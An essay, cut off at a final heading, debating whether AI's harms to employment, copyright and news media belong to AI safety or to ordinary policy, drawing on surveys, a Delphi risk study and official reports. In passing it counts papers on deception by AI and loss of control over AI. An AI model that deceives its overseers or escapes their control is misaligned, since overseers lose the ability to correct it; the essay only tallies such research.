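# AI's harms to jobs, copyright and the media: safety risks or ordinary policy problems?

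## Two ways to class a harm from AI

Artificial intelligence is changing how people work, how writers and musicians earn money, and how the public gets its news. Most of the change now comes from general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do a wide range of tasks. Few people who study the subject deny that some of this change does harm, but they disagree about what sort of problem the harm is. Some treat it as a matter of AI safety, the field that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and tries to prevent it. Others would leave it to the laws and institutions that already deal with employment, copyright and the media.

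Harm to jobs means that employers replace workers with AI, hire fewer of them, or keep them on worse terms, such as lower pay or constant monitoring by software. Authors, artists and musicians complain that developers copy their works to train models without asking or paying, and that the models then produce text, pictures and songs that compete with the originals. Harm to the media takes two forms, which reinforce each other. False reports and machine-made content make it harder to know what to trust, and AI products that summarise reliable news take readers, and therefore revenue, from the organisations that produce it.

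A self-driving truck shows why these harms are hard to classify. If the truck runs a red light and hits someone, it has failed and the remedy is to fix it or take it off the road, but if it drives perfectly, its owner may lay off the human drivers. Every improvement that prevents a crash also makes the truck a better replacement for a driver. Safety tests are designed to find malfunction and misuse, but much of the harm to workers, musicians and newspapers comes from products that work as their makers intended.

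### The tools of each framing

In the safety framing, a harm is a risk from an AI model or its developer, to test for, limit and if necessary stop, before or after release. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have several tools for this. Model evaluations measure a model's abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer promises extra protection or a halt. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. A developer can also hold a model back, or release it in stages to larger and larger groups of users.

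Under the policy framing, the law and institutions of the affected field deal with the harm. A laid-off worker draws unemployment insurance. An author sues for damages over a copied book, or sells a licence to copy it. Regulators can require labels on machine-made content, and competition authorities can act against a company that uses its dominance in one market to take revenue in another. Most of these measures don't require anyone to test a model.

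Cars have long been subject to both kinds of rule. Transport regulators set standards for brakes and seat belts and can make manufacturers recall faulty models. Cars have also congested city streets and put coachmen out of work, effects that crash tests don't measure. Cities manage congestion with parking fees and bus lanes, while coachmen who lost their work needed a new trade or public support.

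The line between the two kinds of rule has moved, though. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) points out that in the first decades of the automobile, people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety. Better cars were also only part of the reason roads became safer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) credits speed limits and road-safety campaigns with part of the fall in pedestrian deaths. The meaning of "AI safety" has changed too. It once referred to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, as ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* noted in 2023. By September 2026, a column in Singapore's *Straits Times*, *A normie's guide to understanding the global AI safety debate*, listed mass unemployment among doomsday scenarios, alongside home-made bioweapons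 and human extinction. Researchers still dispute how wide the definition should be.

### Where a remedy can act

Both framings can fit one harm because a harm develops in steps, and people can intervene at several of them. Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps. A developer builds a capability, users get access to it, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to further losses. Their examples are election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, but a lost job fits as well. For example, a company trains a model that drafts routine legal letters and sells access to it. A law firm uses the model instead of trainees. A graduate can't find a job, and ten years later she still earns less than she would have.

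The developer can step in at the first two points, by not building the capability or by restricting who gets it. Bernardi and colleagues call these measures capability-modifying and all later measures adaptation. A duty to consult staff before automating their work might prevent the harmful use or make it more expensive. Retraining could reduce the initial harm, and unemployment insurance could limit the later effects.

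Their case for adaptation rests largely on the falling cost of training. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, on one estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If competitors can soon build an equal, a developer who withholds a model gains little but time. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. The model that replaces the trainee also lets a tenant write a competent letter to a landlord. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that restriction is not enough on its own, not that developers should stop restricting models.

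A remedy's point of intervention is where it acts, which can be the model, the product built on it, the affected market or the public budget.

| Point of intervention | Lost or worse jobs | Unpaid use of protected works | Weaker media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer delays or withholds a capability | Developer leaves unlicensed works out of the training data | Developer trains the model to admit doubt |
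| Product | Seller bars some uses in its terms of service | Filter blocks near-copies of protected text | Labels on machine-made songs; links to the original report |
| Market | Notice periods; duty to consult staff | Licences; damages | Competition law; payment for news |
| Public budget | Unemployment insurance; retraining | Grants to authors | Money for public broadcasting |

Safety tools are mostly at the top of the table and policy tools mostly at the bottom, with both kinds in the middle. For example, a music service might label AI-generated songs because its own safety team wants it to or because a media law requires it.

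### What the label changes

Governments could use all of these remedies at once. Their choice depends a good deal on what they call the harm, because the label affects whom they consult, which body acts, what evidence counts and what the law may forbid.

How a ministry classes a harm may affect whom it consults. Research on AI's harms has split into AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies bias, privacy loss and other harms to people and groups. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model, with checks by hand, to score how far each paper took up the other field's concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. That is weak evidence of hostility, since a paper on the inner workings of a language model has no particular reason to discuss unfair hiring. But the two groups know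 different things. Among these papers, only those from ethics discuss methods that involve affected people in the work, and they cover labour conditions far more. Ethics researchers treat training on other people's intellectual property as a risk in itself, while safety researchers study training data partly to learn about memorisation, a model's storing of text closely enough to reproduce it. A ministry that classes copyright as a safety issue may well consult researchers who measure memorisation but no novelists.

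The two fields also use different evidence. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, overtaking ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, about 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on systems in actual use. Among ethics papers, 10.5% studied people. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety, taken from company practice, and classed copyright, misinformation and labour as ethics, so a survey of workers would normally count as ethics and widen the gap. The gap still matters for policy because a benchmark score cannot show whether employers hired fewer graduates last year. That takes payroll records, and a copyright court needs to know what a company copied and what the author lost by it.

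If a harm is classed as a safety risk, the developer and the few public bodies able to test models are expected to act. Developers publish frameworks that state which risks will make them add safeguards or stop. Silva and Oduro report that these converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, though Nvidia's covers unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use. For a policy problem, the job falls to ministries, courts and sector regulators, whose record is mixed. Regulators revoked the self-driving company Cruise's licence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a big part of why it fell behind its rival Waymo. They concede that regulators were slow to act on social media, partly because it was hard to trace a social ill to a particular product. Harms to news and public debate look similarly hard to trace, which is a weakness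 of the policy framing.

A danger on the scale of a pandemic can justify stopping a product before it has hurt anyone. It is much harder to justify that for lost jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan explain why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI's unforeseen abilities warrant limits on what companies may release. They give three features of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people on the basis of harm that has not yet happened, it burdens people who are not directly responsible, and it bypasses the normal process of government. Banning the release of a capable model to protect jobs would have the first two features, since the ban would rest on a forecast and restrict developers even though employers make the layoffs. A ruling against a developer for copying books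 has none of them, because the copying has already happened, the developer did it, and a court decides the case. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, similarly argues that the "normal technology" argument as a whole does not count against laws on present harms such as labour displacement and misinformation.

### Four questions

A harm from AI can be classed by what the model can do or by how people use it and pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued for use and context in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They wrote that even a model that refused every request for false information could help a propagandist, who would ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, rejected the blanket claim and argued that some measures belong at the model and others at the system or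 place of use, depending on the case. Harms to jobs also need to be judged case by case. Besides driving, truck drivers inspect the vehicle twice a day, monitor the freight's temperature, load, unload and handle paperwork. A driving system's effect on their employment depends on how firms reorganize those tasks as well as on how well it drives.

A harm can be classed by whether anyone can reverse it or compensate for it. Stopping a product before release makes most sense where nobody can undo the damage. Money can replace lost wages, and Bernardi and colleagues observe that compensation could even leave a worker better off, at least financially. Compensation does less for a craft that nobody learns any more, or for a town whose only newspaper has closed.

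Harms also differ in whether society as a whole loses or some people gain what others lose. A bioweapon attack leaves nearly everyone worse off. When a publisher replaces its translators with AI, the translators lose while the publisher, and perhaps its readers, gain. Such a transfer can still wrong the people who lose, but the natural remedy is to share the gain, since a ban would eliminate it along with the loss.

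That leaves the question of who has the tools and authority to act. A developer can retrain a model, but unemployment benefit has to come from a labour ministry, which usually cannot inspect models. A court can award damages only once somebody sues. Even bodies with legal authority may be unable to use it well. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their preferred course needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for its competence at these. The best practical argument for the safety framing is therefore probably that a handful of developers is easier to reach than a whole labour market.

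### Who leans which way in 2026

Disputes over how to label AI's harms predate the current debate. When the Future of Life Institute published a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced systems, some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers working on AI's risks to society. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, they objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing. The argument intensified again in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from that month, sorts the participants into six groups.

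Two of the groups, the "safetyists" and the effective altruists, use the safety framing mostly for catastrophe. Safetyists research the danger and campaign for regulation, while effective altruists, who aim to do the most good for humanity over the long term, generally fund the work. Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known safetyist, has said that he considers machines much smarter than people a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Both groups give little weight to ordinary job losses and copyright disputes unless they add to a larger danger.

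The AI ethics camp, which includes prominent figures such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, wants attention on present harms, such as the exploitation of workers. Some of its members argue that talk of extinction distracts from these harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers rate AI as more capable of causing one. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and misinformation and job losses stayed among the top worries. One experiment found a possible drop in how serious people thought immediate harms would be, but the next did not reproduce it. The experiments measured opinion just after reading, so they do not show whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other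 harms in research budgets or in parliaments.

The "AI as normal technology" group, led by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues most strongly for treating these harms as policy problems. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, job losses in particular occupations, a polluted information ecosystem and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic risks. Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover, which here means protecting the press and fair labour markets directly. They later conceded in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that they should have said more clearly that resilience applies to such diffuse harms as well as to catastrophic ones.

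Accelerationists and the "tech right" resist most restrictions on AI, whether the harms are classed as safety risks or as ordinary policy problems. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they eliminated. *Doomers and boosters*, a survey of the debate in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, places large technology companies in a cautious middle between these groups and the people they call doomers.

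*AI Triad Dialogue Across Differences*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorts views on AI into only three schools: accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. The populist right, which worries about lost jobs, child safety and the power of technology companies, doesn't obviously fit into any of them. In September 2026 Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, joined the socialist senator Bernie Sanders in calling for tight restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted a treaty with China, a permanent ban on superintelligence, and an immediate pause until scientists had set safety rules. Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and an end to Chinese access to American AI. Most of these are safety measures, but the two men's complaints about AI include lost jobs.

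## A proposal to count every AI harm as a safety matter

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should include all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, whatever the kind of harm and however small. They would include work on misinformation, distortions of democracy, the use of artists' work as training data without consent, and economic harms such as automation that widens inequality.

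Their proposal concerns research. It would affect which studies appear at safety conferences, who can win safety grants and whom politicians ask for advice. It would not require anyone to address lost jobs through model tests or release decisions. The two philosophers count proposals for governing AI as safety research, so an economist who designs better insurance for displaced workers could qualify as a safety researcher. A person can therefore accept their definition and still want the labour ministry to deal with lost jobs.

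### Three definitions in use

Under their own definition, which they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The harm can be present or future, and the researcher can use any method.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would agree with this if asked, but act as though it were false. They describe this gap using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which governs what they actually do. They think the Safety Conception is often manifest in the field, while two narrower ideas are often operative.

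The Catastrophic Conception restricts AI safety, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. The evidence offered is how people in the field describe it. Wikipedia's article, for example, defines AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, and adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. A 2024 paper by several prominent researchers equates the "AI safety problem" with the possible extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity.

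The Engineering Conception is the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which makes engineered systems less dangerous by identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is and managing the overall risk. Its strong form counts work as AI safety only to the extent that it uses these methods. This excludes philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power, and proposals to license very large training runs. It might include a hazard analysis of false news reports, but would probably exclude an economist's study of graduate hiring.

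### What a definition is for

The two philosophers use conceptual engineering, in which a philosopher asks which concept would serve people best and then recommends it. They don't claim that "AI safety" already has the meaning they propose. They think the concept should explain what unites the field's typical projects and help reduce the harms AI causes. They accept that a concept does harm or good only indirectly, by influencing which projects get priority and which experts governments consult.

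On the explanatory purpose, they start with the field's odd mix of research. It includes technical work on anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs outside a system's intended range, and philosophical work on whether agents in general have reasons to seek power. Both aim to prevent harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception can't explain why the two belong together, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special link to catastrophe. It also hides shared causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text in its training data. A definition wider than theirs would also fail, because it would include projects that aren't about harm, and nothing would tie the field together.

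Silva and Oduro's figures support part of this. Their narrow definition of safety centres on catastrophe and loss of control, but the 2,182 papers that met it mostly dealt with other things. Interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of them. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with keeping control of AI, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The true share is surely higher, because the count left out preprints and company reports, where much of that work appears. Many interpretability researchers would also say they do their work to prevent catastrophe.

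By the same count, AI conferences publish little research on jobs, copyright and the media. Among the 4,226 papers that Silva and Oduro classed as ethics, 190 dealt mainly with copyright, consent and the origin of content, 187 with misinformation and public discourse, and 58 with labour, including the work of preparing data for AI. Together these make up about 10% of the ethics papers and 0.6% of all 69,290. Labour economists and copyright scholars mostly publish elsewhere, so the figures don't measure how much research exists. But they suggest that merging the two fields at these conferences would add little expertise on employment.

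Defining the field by its aim also unites it rather loosely. By the same rule, a study of what happened to coachmen after cars replaced them would count as car safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow for some surprising verdicts and could accept this one. But a concept that puts brake engineers and historians of the coaching trade in one field explains less about either group than Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest.

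### Three imagined research communities

The proposal compares how well three ways of organising the people who work on AI safety would reduce harm. In the Safe Scenario, funders and institutions rank projects by how much harm from AI each can be expected to prevent, and governments consult experts based on their knowledge of how to prevent it. The Catastrophic Scenario has the same rules, except that only catastrophic harms from future systems count. In the Engineering Scenario, all harms count, but projects must use recognisable engineering methods and the experts must be engineers.

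If a ministry wanted advice on AI-written news, the community in the Safe Scenario would send whoever knew most about reducing the damage, such as a scholar of propaganda or a former editor. In the Catastrophic Scenario, the scholar could join only by showing that false news could lead to something much worse. In the Engineering Scenario, the editor would be excluded. Both restrictions rule out useful people and projects before anyone has considered their merits, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that both communities would probably reduce harm less than the one in the Safe Scenario.

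They add two practical arguments against the Catastrophic Conception. The first is that research on existing systems is much easier to do and check than research on future ones, but if safety means future catastrophe, anyone who studies a present system must add the premise that the lessons will carry over to later, stronger systems. Two papers could report nearly identical experiments, and only the one whose authors added the premise would count as safety research. The people who add it will tend to be those who already accept the Catastrophic Conception, so the definition tends to exclude the work of those who don't. The second is that if safety concerns only future catastrophe, a developer can talk about safety constantly while resisting effective rules, a practice critics call safety-washing.

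People who fear an AI catastrophe will object that a wider field would neglect it. Proponents reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and would still rank first if it prevents more expected harm than other work. If it doesn't, as they suspect, the narrower community has done less for safety than a wider one would have. They therefore recommend shared conferences and journals, funders who don't require a link to catastrophe, and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams inside AI companies.

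### The assumption of ranking by merit

The comparison is nearly true by construction. Every project on the narrow list is also on the wide list, so if both communities choose the best projects open to them, the one with the wide list can always do at least as well by copying the other's choices. This result requires no facts about AI. It depends on the community with the wide label actually choosing the best projects, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume in their description of the Safe Scenario. The definition determines what counts as safety research, but not what gets funded first.

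Suppose a funder can pay for two projects. The catastrophe projects would prevent 9 and 8 units of harm, and the others would prevent 10, 3 and 2. If the funder chooses the projects that prevent the most harm, it prevents 17 units with the narrow list of catastrophe projects and 19 with the wide list of all five. But if it uses the wide list and favors work that is quick to assess, and the two quickest projects would prevent 10 and 3 units, it prevents only 13, fewer than with the narrow list.

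There are reasons to expect something like this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that work on existing systems is easier to assess, and busy committees prefer work they can assess. The same preference could hurt research on the harms that the wide label is supposed to help. Reviewers used to benchmark scores may agree in principle that a study of payroll records counts as safety research but still reject it. Silva and Oduro want safety researchers to take racial harm seriously, but they warn against reading their results as an argument for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms".

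The paper also contains the best evidence for merging safety and ethics. Several studies found that toxicity filters, hate speech classifiers and alignment training disadvantaged speakers of African American English. Safety methods caused these harms, but the researchers published the findings as ethics work, so the people who build such methods may well have missed them.

The two philosophers' comparison is even-handed, because it assumes perfect ranking in the narrow communities too. The wide label also has a modest advantage. An economist rejected under it can argue that the committee misjudged the project, while the narrow label excludes economists by rule and leaves them nothing to argue about. Whether this advantage outweighs the loss of focus depends on how funders and ministries behave, which the thought experiment can't show.

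### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

The proposal reflects a worry that discussing safety narrowly takes attention away from other concerns. A cruder version of this claim is that warnings of extinction distract people from the damage AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. Warnings of extinction supposedly increase hype and investment, among other effects, and those effects then draw attention away from present harms. Each step is open to doubt. The release of ChatGPT could explain the investment, which in turn led more people to worry about extinction. More investment also need not reduce concern for present harms. According to the paper, however, technology executives who resist regulation while advocating self-regulation could distract from present harms.

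Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments found little evidence for the claim among ordinary readers. They had preregistered the experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting the data. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, and Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the result as proof that the distraction claim is false. That goes too far. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the human-like presentation of AI, recognises that opinion surveys don't measure funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The mechanism that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe works entirely through these, so it could divert grants even if readers kept worrying about their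 jobs.

The experiments do support the two philosophers' broader use of the word "safety". If the public already worries more about job loss and misinformation than about extinction, most people would find a definition of safety that excludes both strange.

### Experts rank 24 risks

A community that ranked projects by merit would need a way to compare a lost job with a cyberattack. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a comparison in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may change their own. Between September and November 2025 they surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks, and 214 of these specialists completed all three rounds. For each risk in their own area, the experts divided 100 percentage points among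 five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or rights on a comparable scale.

The experts did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

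| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | more than 10% | 11% |

False information ranked fifth of the 24 risks for average severity, close behind the top four. Inequality and unemployment ranked lower, but when the experts assumed pragmatic measures, it was one of only five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10%, about level with weapons and cyberattacks. Environmental harm, at 12%, was another. Taken at face value, this is a strong argument for the Safety Conception, because experts on AI risk put a labour-market problem in the same range as the dangers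 that safety frameworks were written for.

These figures shouldn't be taken at face value, because "catastrophic" covers very different things. One panellist pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year, out of work for one year, would amount to a catastrophe by the study's measure, and thought this could easily happen in a future that was good overall. Their lost pay would indeed come to $100 billion. The 11% figure for unemployment may thus refer to a severe recession for one profession, while the 12% for weapons refers to mass death. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across types of harm, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million on their scale.

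The people who rated each risk had declared expertise in it, which meant 66 of the 272 experts for inequality and unemployment and 71 for false information. Specialists tend to take their own subject seriously, and earlier research found that they often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. When all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the whole list, they most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and, tied at 21.6%, dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality. The top five therefore included two threats to public debate but not unemployment.

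The study also did not cover which remedies would work. It ranks dangers, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini need a ranking of projects by how much harm each would prevent. A smaller danger may deserve funding first if it is cheap to remedy.

### Harm and entitlement

The 24 risks do not include copying books, pictures or songs to train a model. The closest is the "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", which covers AI that produces art, music and writing and undercuts the people who used to make them. An author whose books a developer copied without asking has a different complaint, which would stand even if the author's sales did not fall.

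The Safety Conception faces the same difficulty. To show that their definition isn't so broad that it's empty, Harding and Kirk-Giannini list work on the ethics of AI that it excludes. They write that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and that accountability aims first at justice for the people AI has harmed and only partly at preventing further harm. They explain in a note that safety research generally assumes that some outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it, then asks how to prevent it. Work that disputes either assumption usually falls outside the field.

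That rule excludes much of copyright. The law gives authors a claim over their work, and the central dispute about AI training is how far that claim reaches. An author may object to unlicensed copying that doesn't reduce sales, just as a landowner may object to a trespasser who damages nothing. A novelist may also lose half her readers to a rival who has every right to compete with her, so measuring the loss doesn't settle whether anyone owes her anything.

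Harding and Kirk-Giannini nonetheless include the unlicensed use of artists' work in their list of safety topics, under the heading "data theft". The word "theft" implies that such use is unlawful, which courts are still deciding. Their position is consistent, though, because they allow the same research to belong to several fields. Once a court or legislature has decided that a kind of copying is wrong, safety researchers can help prevent it by testing models for memorisation or filtering their output. But that decision has to come first, and expertise in reducing harm doesn't qualify anyone to make it.

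Job losses also raise a question of entitlement, because other people often gain from them, and what the winners owe the losers is a matter of justice. When a publisher replaces its translators, a ranking by harm prevented counts the translators' loss but not the publisher's gain. Such a ranking would therefore favour projects that block useful automation over projects that share its proceeds.

The Safety Conception fits harms to the media better than harms to jobs or copyright. Hardly anyone defends an AI system that invents a bank failure, and researchers can measure how often a system makes things up. The conception fits less well when people disagree about who may decide that a contested claim is false, because that is a question of legitimacy.

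### The case for separate names

Opponents of the wide label were already raising practical objections in March 2024, when Albergotti (2024) collected them in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* for the news site Semafor. The new US AI Safety Institute's mandate then ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, wanted separate names for the effort to prevent that and the effort to make banks' AI lend fairly. "It is usually wiser to think about different problems differently," he said. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked for precision, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

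Yudkowsky also said that many bias researchers scorned the idea of extinction, and he guessed that they were broadening every term for work to prevent it in order to end that work. This was only a guess, but it shows how strongly people can object to a label they are supposed to share.

A more common fear was that a broad definition would make AI safety a partisan issue. Someone who had attended a meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI told Albergotti they worried that such a definition mixed inherently political matters, such as content moderation, with undisputed ones, such as preventing bioweapons. Conservatives might then equate "AI safety" with "woke AI", and work to prevent bioweapons would suffer. Google's Gemini had recently drawn America's founders as Black men, and safety advocates feared that such episodes would discredit the whole field. The same fear applies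 to jobs and copyright, where unions, employers, publishers and technology companies have money at stake on opposite sides.

Albergotti agreed with the critics and drew a comparison with the American agency that protects workers from physical harm on the job. Nobody expects it also to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, check every product and cut carbon emissions, because no single body has the capacity to do all that. This is a good argument about agencies, but it doesn't extend to research. Public health researchers study smoking, road deaths and poverty together, although the regulators that approve medicines do not. The two philosophers' case is strongest if they claim only that a wide research field can coexist with narrow institutions.

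Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, rejected the history behind the complaint. She said academic researchers and the trust and safety teams at technology companies had always defined safety broadly, and the British government narrowed the definition when it set up its own institute in 2023. She pointed out that several of the broader concerns had some support in both American parties, including fraud against older people and algorithmic surveillance of workers. The American and British governments have since narrowed the scope of their institutes, as people with the political worry had predicted, though starting with a narrower scope might not have prevented this.

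In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) calls safety a boundary object, a term that lets different groups cooperate on a loose common understanding without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's executive order on AI put civil rights, disruption to jobs and biosecurity under one heading. The Blueprint described safety largely as protection from discrimination and other harms in normal use, while California's bill SB 1047, which never became law, tied it to mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to fix one meaning, but Wang thinks the dispute keeps open the question of whom AI should be safe for.

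Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour a middle course they call critical bridging, in which the two communities stay separate but share problems. They warn that merging them may be neither feasible nor desirable, because separate groups can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute. Of the papers they examined, only 59 did any bridging, while 72 showed the two fields merely coexisting politely and 32 attacked the other side. Memorisation looks like a good place to try bridging, because people who want to stop a model from leaking private records and people who want to stop it from reciting a novel face much the same technical problem, even if they disagree about priorities.

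### Acting sector by sector

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* calls for resilience, which amounts to a third position. What the field is called matters little to this position. Narayanan and Kapoor share the two philosophers' concern for work and the press, but they disagree with anyone who concludes that AI developers should be the main line of defence. One of their examples is phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. A model can't easily distinguish a fraudulent email from an ordinary one, since the text may be identical, so the mail scanner and the browser are better defences. Similarly, a newspaper's survival depends on its revenue, and a displaced worker's prospects depend on the local labour market.

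They also expect AI to change the economy over decades, because firms take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. If they are right, labour ministries and media regulators have time to learn. But if adoption moves faster than legislation, these bodies will respond late, and restraining AI at the developer will look more attractive, even to people who dislike that approach.

The Delphi study gives them partial support. Saeri and colleagues attribute the persistence of risks such as inequality and concentrated power to market structure and the distribution of income, and they assign these risks to competition policy, labour protection and governance "rather than developer safety teams". One panellist argued that chatbot makers are no more responsible for call-centre workers' jobs than solar cell makers are for coal miners' jobs, and that the duty lies with the companies that adopt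 the chatbots.

Yet across nearly all 24 risks, the panel as a whole gave the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. Another panellist compared developers to social media platforms, where it is better to act on the platform than on millions of individual users. Saeri and colleagues add that hackers, propagandists and weapon-makers can all use the same model, so a safeguard built into it can reduce several risks.

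That reasoning is sound for weapons and for some kinds of false information, where the developer can train the model to refuse or to admit doubt. It is much weaker for jobs, because the same ability that displaces the law firm's trainee also helps the tenant.

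## Two official bodies that narrowed their scope

Official bodies have limited staff and have to choose their subjects. Two that began with a broad idea of AI safety have since narrowed it. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, dropped copyright, bias, privacy and the environment in 2026. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government, changed its name and gave up its focus on bias in 2025. How much this matters depends on whether anyone else took up the subjects they dropped.

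### Copyright as a safety risk

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) appeared in January 2025. Its 96 experts worked under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The report divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It used "systemic" for risks that come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy more than from the abilities of any one model. (European law uses the term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.) The report covered six systemic risks: disruption of the labour market, the gap between the few countries that develop AI and the rest, dependence on a small number of companies, environmental damage, loss of privacy, and copyright infringement. Bias had its own chapter under malfunctions.

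Much of the copyright chapter covered familiar complaints. Developers train models on huge collections of web material, which often include protected works. The legality of this varies by country, and American courts were still hearing the main cases. Models can memorise their training data, and common language models had stored sections of the Harry Potter books. Publishers feared losing revenue to AI news summaries.

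The chapter also gave a reason for safety researchers to care about copyright, even if they have no interest in authors' incomes. Legal uncertainty about copying leads developers who fear lawsuits to disclose less about their training data. Outside researchers then find it harder to estimate how likely a model is to leak private information or produce biased answers.

Meanwhile, website owners had begun to block crawlers, the automated programs that AI developers use to copy web pages. The blocks also hinder web archives, academic research, accessibility tools and security services, which rely on crawlers too. Smaller organisations may suffer most, because large AI companies can pay for licences or build better crawlers. Bengio warned that this problem could outlast the court cases.

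Most of the remedies he discussed depend more on a working market for licences than on model tests. About 60% of popular datasets in the most widely used open repository had missing or incorrect licence information. Companies relied on individually negotiated contracts, and small creators had no clear way to license their work. Developers could also try to filter out near-copies, or to make a model forget protected text, a technique called machine unlearning. But it is hard to build filters that can identify when two texts are too similar, and unlearning often leaves some of the text in the model and damages its other abilities. Filtering and unlearning resemble safety engineering, but the rest of the chapter is closer to ordinary cultural policy.

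### The frontier as a dividing line

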